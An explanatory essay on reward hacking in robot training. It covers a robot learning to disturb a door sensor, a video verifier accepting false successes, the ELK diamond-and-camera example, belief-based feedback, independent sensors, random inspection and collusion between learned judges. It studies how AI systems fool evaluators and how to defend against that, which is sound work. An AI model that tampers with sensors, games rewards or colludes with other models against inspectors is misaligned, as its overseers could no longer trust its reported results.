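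Suppose the robot accidentally knocks the magnet off once in 500 attempts. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that this happens at least once is about 86%. If nobody notices, every later attempt earns the reward, so the rewards no longer distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Now suppose a caretaker replaces the magnet before each attempt but doesn't cancel the rewards earned by knocking it off. If pulling opens the door 60% of the time and an elbow dislodges the magnet 95% of the time, the robot will learn to use its elbow. By contrast, training doesn't make an accidental detector error more frequent if nothing the robot does makes that error more likely.

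### Cases on physical robots

A limited search found no documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a physical robot learned to block a camera or disturb a sensor so that it seemed to succeed. Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 accounts from across machine learning, retell the simulated case from 2017.

A milder problem occurs on real robots when a verifier misjudges a video and training reinforces the mistake. *Robometer* reports an experiment in which a real robot was trained to put corn in a pot using verdicts from RoboReward. RoboReward accepted 45 failed attempts and only 6 successful ones, so 88% of its acceptances were false. The trained policy often dropped the corn in the dish rack. The corn was visible in the video, so a person watching could have corrected the verdict.

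The lack of documented tampering is weak evidence that physical robots won't do it. A robot has to find a trick by chance before training can reinforce it, and physical training can be very short. Lee and colleagues' drawer training lasted 6,000 steps, possibly as few as 86 attempts.

### A diamond and its cameras

The policy that controlled the simulated hand may not have contained any information about whether the hand was holding the ball. A world model is more likely to contain this information, because it has to predict what will happen. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get such a model to report information it contains about the world that its predictions don't show.

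Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people would approve. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep the diamond safe, while another might swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, but both would end with footage of a diamond on its pedestal.

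To predict the footage correctly after tampering, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, so it contains the information that the camera is wrong. But it is trained only to predict the footage accurately, so it outputs a picture of a diamond. Similarly, a world model trained on the door sensor would correctly predict the reading "open" after the robot's elbow hits the magnet.

One remedy is to train an additional part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the door open?", using answers people supply for situations they understand. But two different reporters would give the same answers in those situations. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The human simulator outputs what a person would conclude from the same footage and actions.

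| What the robot does | Sensor | A person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door | open | open | open | open |
| Slips off the handle | shut | shut | shut | shut |
| Knocks the magnet off in plain view | open | shut | shut | shut |
| Knocks the magnet off unseen | open | open | shut | open |

If the training data contain only the first three rows, both reporters score perfectly. If the data also include the fourth row, labelled with the person's wrong answer, training favours the human simulator.

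Christiano, Cotra and Xu go through several ways of improving the data. One is to have a person operate the machinery, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who never thinks of that weakness will answer wrongly, so a reporter that copies the observer will lose points. But a reporter that checks all hundred would still pass, even though it would miss a trick that relies on physics no person understands.

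AI assistants could then extend what people understand, for example through debate. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work as intended. They object that ordinary training may still discover facts far more efficiently than any process people can follow, so the system guarding the diamond could use a fact that people hadn't learned even with the assistants' help.

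These arguments deliberately concern the worst case. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reject a strategy as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it would fail, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. The worst case is also very different from a loose magnet, which anyone can understand once they look at it. Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, has the narrower goal of distinguishing predictions in which the diamond actually stays from those in which it only appears to, by detecting when a prediction arises for an unusual reason.

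### What the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré propose crediting an evaluator's rating to what the evaluator believed the robot did, whereas ordinary training credits it to what the robot really did. If somebody rates a clip highly because they believe the hand is holding the ball, the rating is evidence that they value grasping, but it is not evidence of how much they value a hand in front of a ball.

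They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as "ball held", and add up the value of each:

true value = sum of (strength of each feature × its value to the evaluator)

feedback = sum of (strength the evaluator believes each feature has × its value to the evaluator)

They first assume that researchers know which features matter, how strongly each is present in any behaviour, and what evaluators believe when they see any clip, so that only the values are unknown.

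Suppose a clip can have one of two features, "ball held" or "hand only in front of the ball". An evaluator gives 10 points to a real grasp and 10 to a clip of the hand in front of the ball, which they mistake for a grasp. Because the evaluator believes the ball is held in both clips, the ratings show only that holding the ball is worth 10, not what the other feature is worth. If the evaluator then sees a clip from the side, recognizes the gap and gives 0, the second value is known too. The robot then gets 0 for putting its hand in front of the ball, even in clips where the evaluator still mistakes this for a grasp.

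The paper's main theorem generalizes this. Feedback determines the true value of every behaviour if the features of each behaviour are a weighted sum of what the evaluator believes about some of the clips. If this condition fails, several sets of values may fit the same feedback. In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator overlooks a security hole in a piece of code, and the feedback is compatible with a reward for security holes. Adding another piece of code in which the evaluator spots a hole rules out that reward.

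Nobody has an exact model of an evaluator's beliefs, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is enough if it meets two conditions. It must be able to express every combination of values and feedback that the exact model can, and the feedback must still leave only one answer. Extra assumptions can help. In a toy example inspired by the robot hand, a hand on a two-by-two grid has to press a button, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. The feedback determines the right reward only if the model includes the assumption that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is.

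For real use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from a very capable AI model's internal representations. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, researchers could give that model only what the evaluator saw, instruct it to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They would learn the values from these imitated beliefs and apply them to what really happened. Lang and Forré haven't tested this, and they call the imitation of beliefs their most precarious assumption.

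The method also requires evaluators to recognize every kind of bad behaviour at least some of the time. It needs a full record of what the robot did, which Lang and Forré concede may be unrealistic in complex environments. A simulator has such a record, but a robot at a real door would need more sensors to produce one. The method could therefore make better use of a second view, but it would still need that view.

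### Independent checks

A second sensor helps less if it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose a magnetic switch and a camera each wrongly report "open" after 5% of failed attempts. If their errors are independent, both are wrong after 0.25% of failed attempts. But if 1% of failed attempts knock off the magnet and also leave the arm hiding the gap from the camera, both are wrong after about 1.2%. If the robot is rewarded whenever both sensors report "open", training will favour movements that cause both errors.

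The robot's own joints can serve as another sensor. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* looked for false successes among simulated attempts that the robot had flagged as successful. Joint data revealed almost all of them when the robot had to transfer an object, but only some when it had to insert one. Detecting false insertions reliably required vision. The result for transfers may not carry over to real robots, because it relied on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which a noiseless simulator can measure but a real robot's sensors could not.

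Christiano, Cotra and Xu recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, since a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools them all. Luo and colleagues recommend monitoring training with measurements that are independent of the reward. A sensor on the door's hinge could do this, as long as its readings never affect the robot's reward. The sensor could still give wrong readings by accident, and if developers keep whichever policy scores best on it, they start selecting for its errors too.

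Later physical checks make it harder to maintain a false appearance of success. If the hand has to move the ball ten centimetres to the side but is only in front of it, the ball will stay behind, and even a single camera will show this. If the robot has to drive through the door and the door is closed, the robot will bump into it. Such a check tests only what the next step needs, so it won't reveal a bent hinge on a door that still opens. It also comes too late if the first step has already hurt somebody.

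Random human inspection works best against frequent errors. Suppose a person walks to the door to check a random 5% of reported successes. If half of the reports are false, there is a 95% chance of catching at least one false report within about 120 reports. If only 2% are false, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000 reports. Inspections can also discourage a trick if the robot loses points when caught. For the elbow trick to earn less than the honest pull, the penalty must exceed about six times the reward. The inspector also has to look at the door itself, because the people who rewarded the simulated hand were inspecting too, but only on video.

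People can do some of this work before training starts. The check that Luo and colleagues propose requires somebody to label 120 to 512 attempts, whereas labelling every attempt in one training run would take 5,040 labels. The check's predictions held in all nine of their main simulated comparisons, and they made seven of those predictions before training. On videos of the real arm before this training, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so people labelling those videos would have had a warning. However, people can only label failures that the policy produces before training, so a robot that first hits the magnet in its 800th attempt would pass the check.

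Developers could also reward a second model for exposing false successes. To keep it from objecting to everything, they could give it one point for each exposure that an inspector confirms and deduct a quarter of a point for each false alarm. It would gain from objecting only when it put the chance of a false success above 20%. The closest evidence comes from a verifier that Luo and colleagues trained on attempts labelled by the simulator. When they trained a second drawer policy further using Robometer's score alone, success rose by 8.4 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 3.8. When they multiplied Robometer's score by the verifier's, success rose by 15.5 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. The verifier did just as well without Robometer, so the benefit came from its better labels rather than from having two judges.

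Those labels included failures by policies that had already trained on learned rewards, and no simulator can supply them for a real door. A second model that sees only the original camera's picture also can't reveal what the hand blocks from view, though it could request a side view. Dharna and colleagues warn that when learned models judge other learned models, the two may collude. Rewarding the second model only for exposing false successes that a person has confirmed at the door weakens the incentive to collude, but the model then gains nothing by reporting a false success that the inspector can't recognize.
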